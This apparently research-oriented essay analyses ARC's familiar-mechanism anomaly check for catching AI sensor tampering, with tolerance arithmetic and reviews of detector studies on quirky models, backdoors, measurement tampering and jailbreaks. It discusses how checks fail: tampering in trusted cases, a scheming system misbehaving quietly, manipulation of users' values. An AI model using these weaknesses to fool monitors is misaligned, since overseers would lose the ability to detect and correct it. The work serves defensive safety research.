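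This is in tension with their appendix on manipulation, where they say that honest answers would let a user distinguish two futures that are both beyond human understanding. In one, everyone is dead but happy people appear on camera, and in the other, people really are safe. The user should be able to recognise the second future as safe without knowing why it is. Yet if nobody understands how a strawberry came to exist, that alone seems to mean it lacks the normal history.

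One way to reconcile the two passages is to separate what protected a thing from what made it the thing it is. If an unknown defence saves a woman from a meteor, she is still the woman who was there yesterday, and she grew up in the usual way, so only her escape is mysterious. With the strawberry, the mystery is how it came to be a strawberry. This distinction works well for the meteor but is less clear in medicine. If an AI system builds the woman a new heart atom by atom, part of her was made the way the strawberry was, and she is alive partly because of a process that nobody can follow.

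A designer therefore has to choose a reading, and each has its price:

- **The present state is enough.** The check accepts the meteor defence, the new heart and the assembled strawberry. But somebody must then decide what counts as a heart, a strawberry or a person, which is just the kind of borderline question that narrow elicitation was meant to avoid. A good enough copy of a person might pass.
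- **The history must be normal.** The check rejects copies of people, however good they are. It also rejects the heart and the strawberry, along with any other useful thing that an AI system makes by a process people can't follow. The owner keeps protection and loses much of manufacturing and medicine.

A compromise would require a normal history only for people, and perhaps for their minds. An AI could then produce the strawberry, and probably the heart, by unfamiliar means, but it would be unclear whether it could do the same with the artificial brain tissue. Christiano and colleagues leave room for this compromise, since they say only that we *may* want a strawberry that someone picked from a plant, and a user who just wants something to eat needn't insist on that.

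But the user may also want to know whether the lunch is safe, and narrow answers give little help with that. One assembled strawberry might be wholesome, while another might carry a virus that slowly changes what people value. The honest answer about the origin of either could be that something beyond human understanding happened, so the user can only accept both or reject both. Requiring a normal history is crude, but it would keep out the strawberry with the virus.

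ARC later tried to replace these intuitions with a procedure. *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that moves across the grid. The post proposes locating gliders inside a model by searching for the reason that certain parts of the model's output are correlated. According to the post, the same approach would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum physics. This could make the choice of reading explicit. If the chosen correlations are between colour, smell and taste, an assembled strawberry has them for much the same reason as any other strawberry, namely its chemistry. That is no longer true if the correlations also link the strawberry to a plant that somebody saw growing last week, because the assembled strawberry didn't grow on a plant.

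### How often would a good outcome look abnormal?

If such cases are rare, the owner can accept either reading. Matolcsi and his former colleagues at ARC disagreed about how rare they are, although the check they had in mind had no separate rule for excusing new means. He thought false alarms would arise not only in exotic cases like duelling nanobots, but even when a robber brought a somewhat different type of drilling machine.

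Without an algorithm, both sides were guessing how finely a future method would divide mechanisms, and they couldn't find out by surveying robberies. They agreed that ARC needed an answer even if the cases were rare, because it was aiming for methods that work in the worst case. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 counted false positives among the objections that seemed most serious.

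The bet on familiar outcomes gives a clear answer for the drill but not for the nanobots. With the drill, a thief tries to break in and fails, and the diamond never moves. The type of drill doesn't matter if the check covers only the outcome. In the nanobot example, the robber's swarm picks up the diamond, which falls back into place when the defenders destroy the swarm. It is the same diamond throughout, but the explanation that it looks the same because nobody disturbed it is now false. The plan passes if "normal" only requires the original diamond to be there, but not if it requires the diamond to have stayed still.

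The bet probably removes the everyday false alarms that worried Matolcsi and leaves some of the strange ones. Christiano similarly wrote in his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center that a system barred from using certain new mechanisms can still behave in superhuman ways. In many cases, he wrote, it can carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond still appears on camera through the same mechanism. How far developers could extend this approach would depend on how the system's internal reasoning is organised.

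The frequency of false alarms also depends on the kind of work. An AI system that guards buildings or treats common illnesses mostly aims for conditions that people have seen many times, while one that designs new foods, new organs or new ways for people to think aims for conditions that nobody has seen. A designer would be wrong to assume that false alarms are rare for the second system because they are rare for the first.

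### Competition from less restricted systems

The people who rely on such a system may have rivals who accept no limits, and Christiano and colleagues want people who choose a cautious path to stay competitive. They say that their first two critical assumptions amount to what Christiano has called strategy stealing, which is roughly the idea that if a power-seeking AI system can gain influence in some way, a system that works for people can gain it in the same way. They expect good results if the people's system is as smart as its rivals, is minimally competent at reasoning about humans, and answers honestly about the futures it predicts. If no AI system can gain lasting influence, the people's system doesn't need to try.

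Competition would almost certainly force an AI system to use unfamiliar means. A defender who may use only methods from last year's trusted cases will lose to an attacker with new weapons. This is the best argument for judging outcomes instead of means, since a system judged by outcomes can answer a new weapon with a new defence without being penalised for its novelty.

The case is harder if the attack is on people themselves. Suppose a rival releases an engineered disease, and the only defence in time is to put microscopic machines in everyone's blood. People stay healthy, but they now depend on machinery they don't understand. A designer could still accept this defence, because the machines leave people's decisions alone. But if the disease attacked the brain, the defence might have to work on neurons, and the appendices list tiny computers that control neurons among the things a check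 should catch. The bet would then do the most harm when people most needed help.

A rival also doesn't need to keep anyone in a familiar condition, whereas the people's system must set aside food, air and safe places to live. The first critical assumption is that this burden is small. That seems plausible for food and shelter, which take up a small part of what an advanced economy could produce. It is less obvious for time, because if people need decades of ordinary life to decide what they want, their system has to hold its position for decades. On a related problem, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he thought it less likely than not that the world could delay uncontrollable AI by four years, even in response to dramatic evidence of danger.

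### Slow manipulation

The most serious gap in the bet is that someone can remain alive, healthy and happy while another party changes what they want. At the end of a day, people can tell that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but they may not be able to tell that a clever acquaintance has talked them into something they wouldn't really endorse. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that narrow answers won't reveal this. People treat whatever they can't model as noise, so a plan that works through causes they don't understand looks to them just like bad luck.

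Their example is a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer whose only goal is to have more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can look back and find nothing wrong. His life was normal and the cameras recorded it correctly, so a check on familiar outcomes would pass every day. The damage is worse in the delegation scheme, because his later self decides what counts as good.

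The proposed remedy relies on such effects being rare unless someone aims for them. Before the man watched anything, he would have been indifferent between many advertisements. If 999 out of 1,000 of these would have left him thinking little of paperclips, the version of him who loves them is an outlier. The AI system can therefore give weight to what he would typically conclude across all the worlds that look equally good to him today. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even know that it was manipulative.

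But an outlier can also be right. If 999 versions of the man never come across a certain moral argument and one does, averaging will discount that one's new view along with the love of paperclips. This is the same problem as with the benign novel plan, applied to a change of mind. The appendices give a related example in which people slowly lose their reason in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in the one they are used to. Averaging over atmospheres would then make sanity look like the exception. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues would have the system prefer conditions close to those that humans are adapted to, which might mean shielding people from some changes or making agreements with other AI systems to slow those changes. Either measure would protect people but also hold back useful changes.

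The remedy also has technical gaps. To defend against an attacker, the system must work out what people would have concluded if the attacker had acted differently. Working this out is relatively easy for the system's own actions, which it compares anyway, but much harder for another agent's actions. The authors thought it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after someone had solved narrow elicitation.

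The people's own AI system may also have a motive to manipulate them, because making its future judges easy to please may take less effort than winning resources for them in a competitive economy. The appendices propose that the people who evaluate a possible world should not be the people living in it, so that the system gains nothing by changing the inhabitants' standards. In his 2026 account for the Alignment Research Center, Winer still treated this separation as necessary and an unsolved technical problem.

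In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said he hopes ARC's newer methods will produce an estimator that predicts how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a system starts trying to take over, unless an investigation would miss the takeover. People could instead ask what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thought an answer would give ARC most of what it wants, though it would still be "far from bulletproof". To go further, developers would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, such as a real diamond in the vault, and he said his ideas about how to do this were far from complete.

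## How strict to make the test

Anyone who looks for anomalies has to decide how unusual something must be before it counts as one. Mark Xu explained ordinary anomaly detection to Filan with the example of a factory that measures its widgets and doesn't sell any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. With a tighter limit, the factory would sell fewer bad widgets but throw away more good ones.

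The familiar-mechanism check needs a similar limit, whichever part of the causal story it covers. This limit is the tolerance, ε, the share of good-looking outcomes in the trusted cases that the check may leave unexplained. A higher tolerance makes the check stricter, because it can treat more mechanisms as suspect when it may leave more outcomes unexplained.

### The rule

Christiano set out the rule in the appendix to his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center. He begins with a simplified vault in which the diamond can appear safe for *n* separate reasons, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. Some of these may be bad reasons, such as sensor tampering or a fake diamond, and nobody knows which ones. The owner assumes only that the bad reasons together account for no more than a share ε of the good-looking outcomes. The check then works like this:

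1. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ). Any such set might be the full list of honest reasons.
2. Take a new plan whose forecast shows the diamond, and find how much of that forecast each plausibly good set explains.
3. Give the plan the lowest of these scores. If even one plausibly good set fails to explain the forecast, assume that the diamond may appear safe for a bad reason, and choose another plan.

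The tolerance ε must exceed the chance of tampering in the trusted cases. If tampering accounted for more than ε, no plausibly good set could leave it out. Every set would then explain a tampering plan perfectly, and the check would accept the plan. Christiano adds that tampering may have some probability in the situations the trusted cases come from, even if it occurs in none of the actual cases. The best explanation of the predictor's behaviour would then include tampering as a mechanism.

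Xu described the same test as a search for a mismatch. Leaving out a mechanism might make an explanation only one part in a thousand worse on the trusted cases, yet leave it unable to account for the new case at all. That mismatch is a reason to suspect that the new case works quite differently. Xu's example required the explanation to cover 99.9% of the trusted behaviour (ε = 0.001).

In a real network, the reasons would overlap and feed into one another. Christiano proposes to apply the same rule to "sub-explanations", which keep some of an explanation's mechanisms and ignore the rest. Designers would have to allow only selections that resemble picking terms from a sum. If a selection could single out individual cases, as a trained classifier can, some selection would cover all the trusted cases and leave out only the new plan, so the check would reject every new plan. In the comments under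 the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano listed several steps that could fail, including limiting the number of sub-explanations to avoid false alarms. He was less worried about using AI to search for sub-explanations, because a computer can quickly verify whether a proposed one covers the trusted cases and misses the new one.

### A worked example

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases for five reasons. Walls account for 0.70 of these cases, locks for 0.25, guards for 0.0494, a rare honest defence for 0.0005, and sensor tampering for 0.0001. The owner sees the five shares but doesn't know which reason is bad.

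At ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must cover at least 0.999. The set that leaves out the rare defence covers 0.9995, so it qualifies. That set explains nothing about a plan that relies on the rare defence, so the plan scores zero and the check rejects it. The check rejects tampering in the same way, because the set that leaves out tampering covers 0.9999.

At ε = 0.0002, a set must cover at least 0.9998. Every plausibly good set must now include the rare defence, so the plan gets a full score. A set can still leave out tampering. The table also includes a tolerance that is too low and a defence that never occurs in the trusted cases.

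| Tolerance ε | Share a set must cover | Walls, locks, guards | Rare honest defence (0.0005) | Tampering (0.0001) | New honest defence (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.0002 | 0.9998 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.00005 | 0.99995 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

In this simple setting, a plan that relies on a single reason fails the test whenever that reason's share is no larger than ε. The owner therefore wants ε to be between 0.0001 and 0.0005. But the shares alone don't reveal this range, since a reason with a share of 0.0001 could just as well be an honest defence. And if the honest defence were rarer than tampering, no value of ε would accept the honest defence and reject tampering.

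The new defence in the last column fails at every setting, even at ε = 0. It accounts for none of the trusted outcomes, so a set that leaves it out still covers just as many of them.

Some plans would rely on several reasons. If 60% of a forecast's strength came from a wall and 40% from the rare defence, the plan would score 0.6 at ε = 0.001. Christiano gives no cutoff for such scores, so a designer would have to choose both a cutoff and ε.

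### False rejections in ordinary situations

At ε = 0.001, the check rejects an honest defence. But in situations like those in the trusted cases, this defence accounts for only 5 in 10,000 good outcomes, and the owner can often use another plan. Christiano considers such false rejections mild and "extremely manageable".

The check can reject many good plans if honest outcomes come from many rare mechanisms. Christiano imagines that a billion equally important factors make the diamond look safe, perhaps a billion different types of object permanence, and that ε is one in a billion. If a plan relies on type number 79,927,168, the check can't tell that type from sensor tampering, because either might be the one-in-a-billion bad reason. The same is true of the other types, so the check would reject every plan that relies on a single type, even though nothing unusual has happened.

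Xu argued that false rejections should normally be rare. He imagined an AI system that turns against people with a probability of one in a billion, and a check that approves every mechanism seen in the trusted cases and flags all others. If a harmless mechanism hasn't appeared in a million trusted cases, its frequency is probably not much higher than one in a million. False rejections should therefore occur at a rate of about one over the number of trusted cases, and the owner can lower the rate by collecting more cases.

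This works for one rare mechanism but not for many. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) studies how much of a population a random sample is likely to miss. If a kind of thing has probability *p*, the chance that *t* samples all miss it and the next one contains it is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵗ, which is at most 1/(*et*), where *e* is about 2.718. For a million trusted cases, that is about 1 in 2.7 million, slightly better than Xu's figure. But the chances for different kinds add up, so with a thousand kinds of mechanism the limit rises to about 1 in 2,700.

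If there are more kinds than samples, the guarantee is much weaker. A million trusted cases drawn from Christiano's billion equally common kinds would include at most a million of those kinds, so the next honest plan would have at least a 99.9% chance of using one absent from the trusted cases. Berend and Kontorovich also show that if the number of kinds is unlimited, the unseen share can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

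An owner who could count mechanisms could estimate in advance how many ordinary plans would use one that the check had never seen. Alan Turing worked on a method for this kind of estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It estimates the unseen share by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the sample size. For example, if 300 of a million trusted cases each relied on a mechanism that no other case used, the owner could expect about 0.03% of ordinary plans to use an unseen mechanism. But nobody has a general way to list or count a network's mechanisms.

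### Cleaner trusted cases

One remedy Christiano suggests is a smaller ε, which is safe only if tampering is rarer still. If the owner in the worked example removed all tampering from the trusted cases, and the predictor gave it zero probability in such situations, ε could be zero. The check would then accept every honest reason that occurs in those situations, however rare.

Xu's rule already works like this, since it approves anything that appears even once in the trusted cases. A single instance of tampering among a million of them would therefore put tampering on the approved list. Xu acknowledged that he was assuming there was none.

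Statisticians have studied how an unclean set affects simpler detectors. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, consider a detector that scores each example for strangeness and flags a new example if too few of the reference examples score as high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference examples are outliers with the highest scores, and the detector flags only the strangest 2%. A new outlier that is stranger than half of those 50 still has 25 examples above it, which puts it just outside the top 2%, so the detector misses it. With a clean set, no reference example would have scored as high, and the detector would have flagged it.

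So contamination tends to cause missed outliers rather than false alarms. Bashari and colleagues proved this for cases where outliers usually score higher than normal examples, and found the same pattern in nine datasets. The familiar-mechanism check should behave similarly. Tampering in the trusted cases makes tampering look familiar, and false rejections increase only when the owner raises ε to compensate.

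Cleaning the data by deleting everything that looks suspicious also deletes honest but unusual examples, and Bashari and colleagues found that this can push the false-alarm rate well above the intended level. In the vault, it would remove the clever defences and reduce their small shares to zero. The researchers got better results when people labelled the most suspicious examples, perhaps 50 of them, and deleted only the confirmed outliers.

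The owner of a vault may not be able to copy that method, because the most dangerous tampering is the kind that people can't recognise even on inspection. The proof also assumes that the outliers aren't adversarial, but a planner that searches for good-looking forecasts might find tampering that closely resembles normal cases.

Xu suggested that clean cases could also come from a system too weak to tamper. A network with random, untrained settings takes no coherent actions, so it can't hack all the sensors, and any diamond on camera is probably real. ARC likewise thinks it is much easier to protect sensors from random actions than from a powerful AI system. But a system that acts at random won't trap a thief either, so trusted cases from weak systems would contain few clever defences as well as little tampering. The owner would avoid some mild false rejections, but more good plans would look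 entirely new.

### Plans in the usual proportions

Instead of making ε smaller, Christiano proposes asking the AI system for plans that use the various mechanisms in roughly their normal proportions. This would help with the billion types of object permanence. When a planner can choose any plan, one that relies on a one-in-a-billion mechanism is suspicious, because the search might settle on tampering every time. Requiring the planner to use each mechanism about as often as it occurs in the trusted cases would keep tampering about as rare as it was there. The owner could then accept a plan that uses type number 79,927,168 without ruling out that this type is the bad one.

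But the planner can no longer always use the method that works best. Suppose walls stop 90% of thieves and every other honest method stops 99%. A planner that is free to use locks every time succeeds 99% of the time, while one that has to use walls for 70% of its plans succeeds about 93% of the time. The owner's success rate falls by about six percentage points even though the check hasn't rejected any plans.

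Some tampering would also get through. At the worked example's rate of 0.0001, the chance of at least one instance in 10,000 plans is about 63%. That might be tolerable when guarding a diamond, but not if a single successful act of tampering would let an AI system take over. An owner who relied on normal proportions would therefore still need very clean trusted cases.

### When the situation is new

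Both remedies assume that the honest mechanism appears at least occasionally in the trusted cases. Xu calls this the "in-distribution" problem, where new plans come from the same range of situations as the trusted cases. He separates it from the "out-of-distribution" problem, where the situation itself has changed. His one-in-a-million argument applies only in-distribution. Similarly, users of the kind of detector that Bashari and colleagues study can fix the false-alarm rate in advance if the reference set is clean, but only for normal examples from the same source as that set.

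Such a guarantee can fail quickly. The trusted cases for Xu's system all predate 2023, so an explanation can treat the result of a date test as fixed and still cover all the trusted behaviour. In 2024, the check may therefore reject a plan even at ε = 0.

Collecting more data from before 2023 doesn't help, because none of it comes from 2024. The errors are also correlated, since every plan made in 2024 has the new date. If the forecasts depend on that test, false rejections could rise overnight from one in a million plans to nearly all of them.

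The date can make a difference to a model. Filan gave the example of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023. Nobody had said anything like that during its training. The absence of thieves can be constant across the trusted cases, just as the date can, so the first robbery would cause the same errors.

How much this matters depends on what the check is for. If it is meant to catch an AI system turning on its users, Christiano thinks it may be acceptable to flag every new situation and have people supervise what follows. If it is meant to let a planner protect the diamond by methods its owner can't follow, he considers it "absolutely necessary" that the check works in new situations.

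Xu told Filan that a check that worked only in-distribution would not be very useful for getting honest answers from a model. But he would have been surprised to end up with one, because he thought the whole approach would most likely fail, and that if it worked at all, it would probably work in new situations too.

### A narrow or a broad "usual reason"

The tolerance ε applies to each mechanism that the explanation distinguishes, so a designer can change the verdicts without changing ε by grouping the mechanisms differently. In the worked example, the check rejects the rare defence at ε = 0.001. If the designer classed that defence as a kind of lock, the combined share would be 0.2505 and the plan would pass. If the designer divided guards into 500 equally common types, each would have a share of about 0.0001, and the check would reject all of them even at ε = 0.0002. A broad enough description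 could also make the check accept a defence that never appeared in the trusted cases, for instance by treating a trapdoor as a kind of lock.

The test's error rate depends on the trade-off Matolcsi described between defining the "usual reason" narrowly and defining it broadly. Narrow definitions cause false alarms, because many honest plans then work through mechanisms that account for little or none of the good behaviour in the trusted cases. A broad definition, such as "it does whatever serves its power", explains all of a scheming system's good behaviour in the trusted cases, and its later betrayal as well. That reason has a share of 1, so no useful tolerance can exclude it. In that case, the rule's assumption that bad reasons account for at most ε is false.

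Christiano's answer to Vikrant Varma's deceptive predictor avoids this with a narrower description, in which the decision to be honest is a separate, fixed quantity. But a check that holds the decision fixed will also hold the date fixed, because neither varied in the trusted cases. Nothing in the rule marks a change in the decision as dangerous and a change in the date as harmless.

Matolcsi's worry about small, unnoticed acts of subversion makes it harder to choose ε. Suppose the system quietly misbehaved in 3 of every 1,000 trusted cases. Its decision then varied across those cases, and at ε = 0.001 every plausibly good explanation has to include the decision to misbehave, so a later betrayal might count as familiar. The owner could raise ε to 0.005 to exclude the betrayal, but the check would also reject any plan that relied on an honest mechanism responsible for half a percent or less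 of the trusted outcomes.

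## Testing whether a detector rejects harmless novelty

Once a designer has decided what the check covers and how strict it is, the next step would be to run it on plans with known outcomes and count the good ones it rejects. Nobody can do this with the full check yet because it has no algorithm. Researchers have, however, tested simpler detectors on networks that do the same job in two ways, one normal and one abnormal. These experiments give fairly good evidence on whether a detector can catch a known kind of bad behaviour, but very little on whether it would accept good behaviour that works in a new way.

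### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer two-choice questions on twelve topics, including arithmetic, geography and the tone of reviews. The models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for Bob 12 + 14 is 36. The researchers always know from the name which way the model is answering.

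The researchers used only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, to set the detector's baseline for what is normal. At every layer of the network, they trained a small classifier to predict the model's answer from its internal activity. They combined the classifiers' outputs into one list of numbers per question, then calculated the average list and how the numbers usually vary together. A new question's anomaly score is its distance from that average, with differences counting for more where the easy questions vary little. They then tested the detector on the hardest quarter of the questions, from both Alice and Bob.

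The average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was about 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question of Bob's gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen question of Alice's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several arithmetic tasks reached 1, while a task about book authors reached only about 0.8.

Alice's hard questions are harmless, and the detector hadn't seen anything like them. But adding large numbers presumably uses the same mechanism as adding small ones, so the questions aren't really benign novel cases. They are closer to the example of the thief with a different drill than to the example of the trap at the door.

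The AUROC also doesn't measure how many of Alice's hard questions the detector would reject. Suppose the trusted questions score between 1 and 2, Alice's hard questions between 5 and 6, and Bob's between 9 and 10. The AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet a designer who sets the threshold at 2, because every trusted question falls below it, will reject every hard question that Alice answers correctly. A threshold of 7 would separate Alice's hard questions from Bob's without error, but the designer would need labelled hard questions to find it, and has none. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult here.

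### New names, harder questions

The original detector could succeed just by detecting the name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this more difficult by using 16 names with the same effect as "Alice" and 16 with the same effect as "Bob". The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Normal test questions were therefore harder than the trusted ones and also had unfamiliar names.

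Among detectors that judge questions one at a time, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, the average over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each arithmetic task but between 0.42 and 0.53 for the other topics. The low scores were partly due to Llama itself, which on some topics had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so for questions about city populations, and the detectors still averaged 0.49 there, compared with 0.91 on Mistral.

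The population task also contained a large, unplanned, harmless change. The right answer was "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard question put to an Alice-like name. A similar reversal affected over 99% of the science questions. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how the detectors would perform. On Mistral, the detectors did well on the population questions but averaged only 0.52 on the science ones. A detector can therefore work despite a complete reversal of the right answers, although the reversal may have contributed to the failure on science. These two tasks come closest to harmless novelty in the quirky-model experiments, but they involve new answers rather than, as far as anyone knows, a new way of reaching them.

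EleutherAI, the group behind the quirky models, examined the population task more closely in a research update. In a middle layer of Mistral, Bob's answers differed from Alice's mainly along one direction of internal activity, and Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones along another. The second direction may track the size of the city. If it does, a detector that ignored city size could pass Alice's hard questions and still catch Bob. But a score based on distance adds the two differences together, and the trusted questions can't be used to tell which one is harmless. On questions about the tone of reviews, plots for that layer showed no clear separation between Alice and Bob.

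Adding more detectors may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on internal activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. If one wrongly rejects a plan, another of the same type may well reject it too.

### Shared dependence on parameters

The functional-attribution method makes many small random changes to the network's parameters and records how each change affects the model's error on every example. It doesn't measure internal activity. If two examples use the same mechanism, the model's errors on them should rise and fall together. The method flags a new example if its error hardly correlates with the errors on the trusted examples.

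*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a planted response. On one model trained to hide its backdoor from activity-based detectors, the method scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91. The method also scored 1.00 on the quirky addition task, but the test questions there were no harder than the trusted ones. That result therefore isn't comparable with the earlier 0.94, and it doesn't show whether the method would flag harmless changes.

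The other tests also left out benign novel cases. One experiment showed photographs of house numbers to a network that sorts images into ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and counted the method as successful if it distinguished those photographs from the animals and vehicles. This is reasonable for a classifier when none of its ten categories fits a house number, but applying the same standard to a planner would mean rejecting harmless plans that work, just because they are unfamiliar.

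The paper's theory gives a more specific reason to worry. A backdoor has to depend largely on parameters that can change without spoiling the network's normal behaviour, or it would interfere with that behaviour and people would notice. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, 208 directions of parameter change captured 90% of what normal examples depended on, but capturing the same share for backdoored examples took 1,605. A clever defence that the trusted cases never use, such as a trap, should show a similar pattern, because a developer could alter whatever computes the trap's effect without changing any forecast of a quiet night. If the theory is right, the method should flag the trap as well as the tampering.

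It might still tell them apart. The paper's plots show separate clusters for two backdoors in one language model, and for house numbers, backdoored images and deliberately distorted images in another network. Someone would then have to work out which cluster was harmless.

### Vaults made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the SmartVault. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond is there. The actions come from 29 easy templates, which can't produce tampering, and 76 hard ones. The trusted programs use only the easy templates.

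When all three measurements indicate a diamond, the case is a "real positive" if the diamond is there and a "fake positive" if it isn't. In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass instead of the diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the other two measurements still look right.

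This benchmark contains good outcomes among unfamiliar actions. In the untrusted part of the vault's training data, real positives outnumber fake ones by four to one. But Roger and colleagues report only how well each method ranks real positives above fake ones. They set no threshold, so we can't tell how many good programs a detector would have blocked. They also left some difficult cases out of the final test. In these programs the diamond was safe, but at least one measurement would have looked good even if the diamond had been missing. Leaving them out was sensible, because developers may want to discourage tampering even when it makes no difference. But an owner worried about lost capability would want those programs included, or at least counted separately.

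One of their methods, "dirtiness probing", assumes that honest and tampered outcomes are both unfamiliar but that tampered ones are stranger. A classifier learns to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted ones, in the hope that it will be more confident about the tampered ones. This worked on three of the datasets. It failed on the one closest to everyday work, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is really correct, and simpler methods did better there. I don't expect the assumption to hold in general, because a real cure with entirely new chemistry is surely stranger than one faked with old footage of a healthy patient.

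### False alarms on harmless inputs

Some researchers in neighbouring fields count false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read a language model's internals to spot jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. The type of prompt seems responsible for the increase, because the false-alarm rate was lower when they set the threshold on an equally small sample of real users' prompts.

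Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it cut the detector's average detection rate on the model Llama 2 from 97% to 57%. On Llama 3, the detector caught only 1 of 500 prompts from one family of attacks, even though its AUROC for that family was 0.92. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling that family to the detector's reference set, it caught all of that family's prompts, but its average detection rate on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%.

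*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector of adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. It adds random noise to ordinary images and keeps only those that the classifier still labels as before. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector flagged just under 5% of images with mild noise but 17.5% of images with strong noise. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of clean images, it still flagged 12.4% of images with strong noise.

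*USAD* (2026) has a better result. It uses newer photographs of the same ten kinds of object as the harmless change, and an adversarial attack as the harmful one. Two versions of the detector caught every attack while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless batches. With the thresholds adjusted so that only 1% of the new photographs set off an alarm, they still caught over 99% of attacks. However, the detector tests images in batches, so it has more evidence than a check on a single plan would.

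None of these harmless inputs is known to need a new mechanism. A classifier probably recognises a noisy image of a cat much as it recognises a clean one. But these studies show that a false-alarm rate measured on familiar examples can be several times too low for unfamiliar ones, even when the difference is superficial.

### A test with three groups

To find out whether good new plans would pass, researchers need to test familiar good plans, new good plans and tampering plans separately. For the vault, the test could go like this:

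1. Sort the honest plans by how they work, and keep some kinds out of the trusted cases altogether. The trusted cases might include walls and locks but no traps or decoys.
2. Fit the detector to the trusted cases. Set its threshold on further walls and locks, so that it flags, say, 1% of them.
3. Without changing anything, run it on fresh walls and locks, on the traps and decoys, and on several kinds of tampering.
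4. Report the share of plans it flags in each group, along with the AUROC for tampering against the traps and decoys alone.
5. Repeat the test with other kinds of honest plan held out.

Security researchers already do something similar. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) generates artificial computer logs that include legitimate work resembling an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. It gives this work its own label and reports the false alarms on it separately.

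Suppose that the detector examines 10,000 plans, with these invented results:

| Group | Plans | Share flagged | Plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar good plans | 9,890 | 1% | about 99 |
| New good plans | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Tampering plans | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The detector has rejected about 179 of the 9,990 good plans, an overall false-rejection rate of 1.8%. The rate is this low even though the detector has blocked four-fifths of the good plans that work in a new way, because there are so few of them.

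AUROC can also hide the problem. If each plan's only score is whether the detector flagged it, the AUROC for distinguishing tampering from all good plans is 0.94, which happens to match the average for the first quirky models. For distinguishing tampering from the new good plans alone, it is 0.55, barely better than guessing.

How bad the 80% figure is depends on what the check covers. A check that covers the means is supposed to reject a trap it has never seen, so a high figure shows that it is working as designed and that the design sacrifices a lot of capability. If the check covers only the sensor link, the same figure would mean that it had failed.

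The hardest part of the test is making sure that the new good plans succeed through a new mechanism. If the diamond would have been safe without the trap, the plan is an ordinary success that happens to include a trap. The code vaults of Roger and colleagues would suit this check well, because a researcher can delete the protector's action, run the program again and see whether the diamond disappears. Their data already include real positives from unfamiliar actions, so sorting those would probably be enough to build a first version of the test.

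This test is harder to run on trained networks. Erik Jenner, who works on experimental anomaly detection, writes in a post written with colleagues' help that there is no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism and that benchmarks may be poor stand-ins for the real problem. A commenter suggested using prompts that force a model to answer "170" to any sum. Someone replied that when 170 is the right answer, it may be hard to tell how much the abnormal mechanism contributed. The same difficulty arises with any good new mechanism, because its output is right by definition.

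The number of kinds of plan in the test matters more than the number of plans, because a detector may accept or reject all the plans of one kind together. If a detector accepts one harmless plan from each of 59 independently chosen unfamiliar kinds, the designer can be about 95% confident that it would reject fewer than 5% of harmless, unfamiliar plans, but only if future plans come from the same mix of kinds.

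### When no better detector exists

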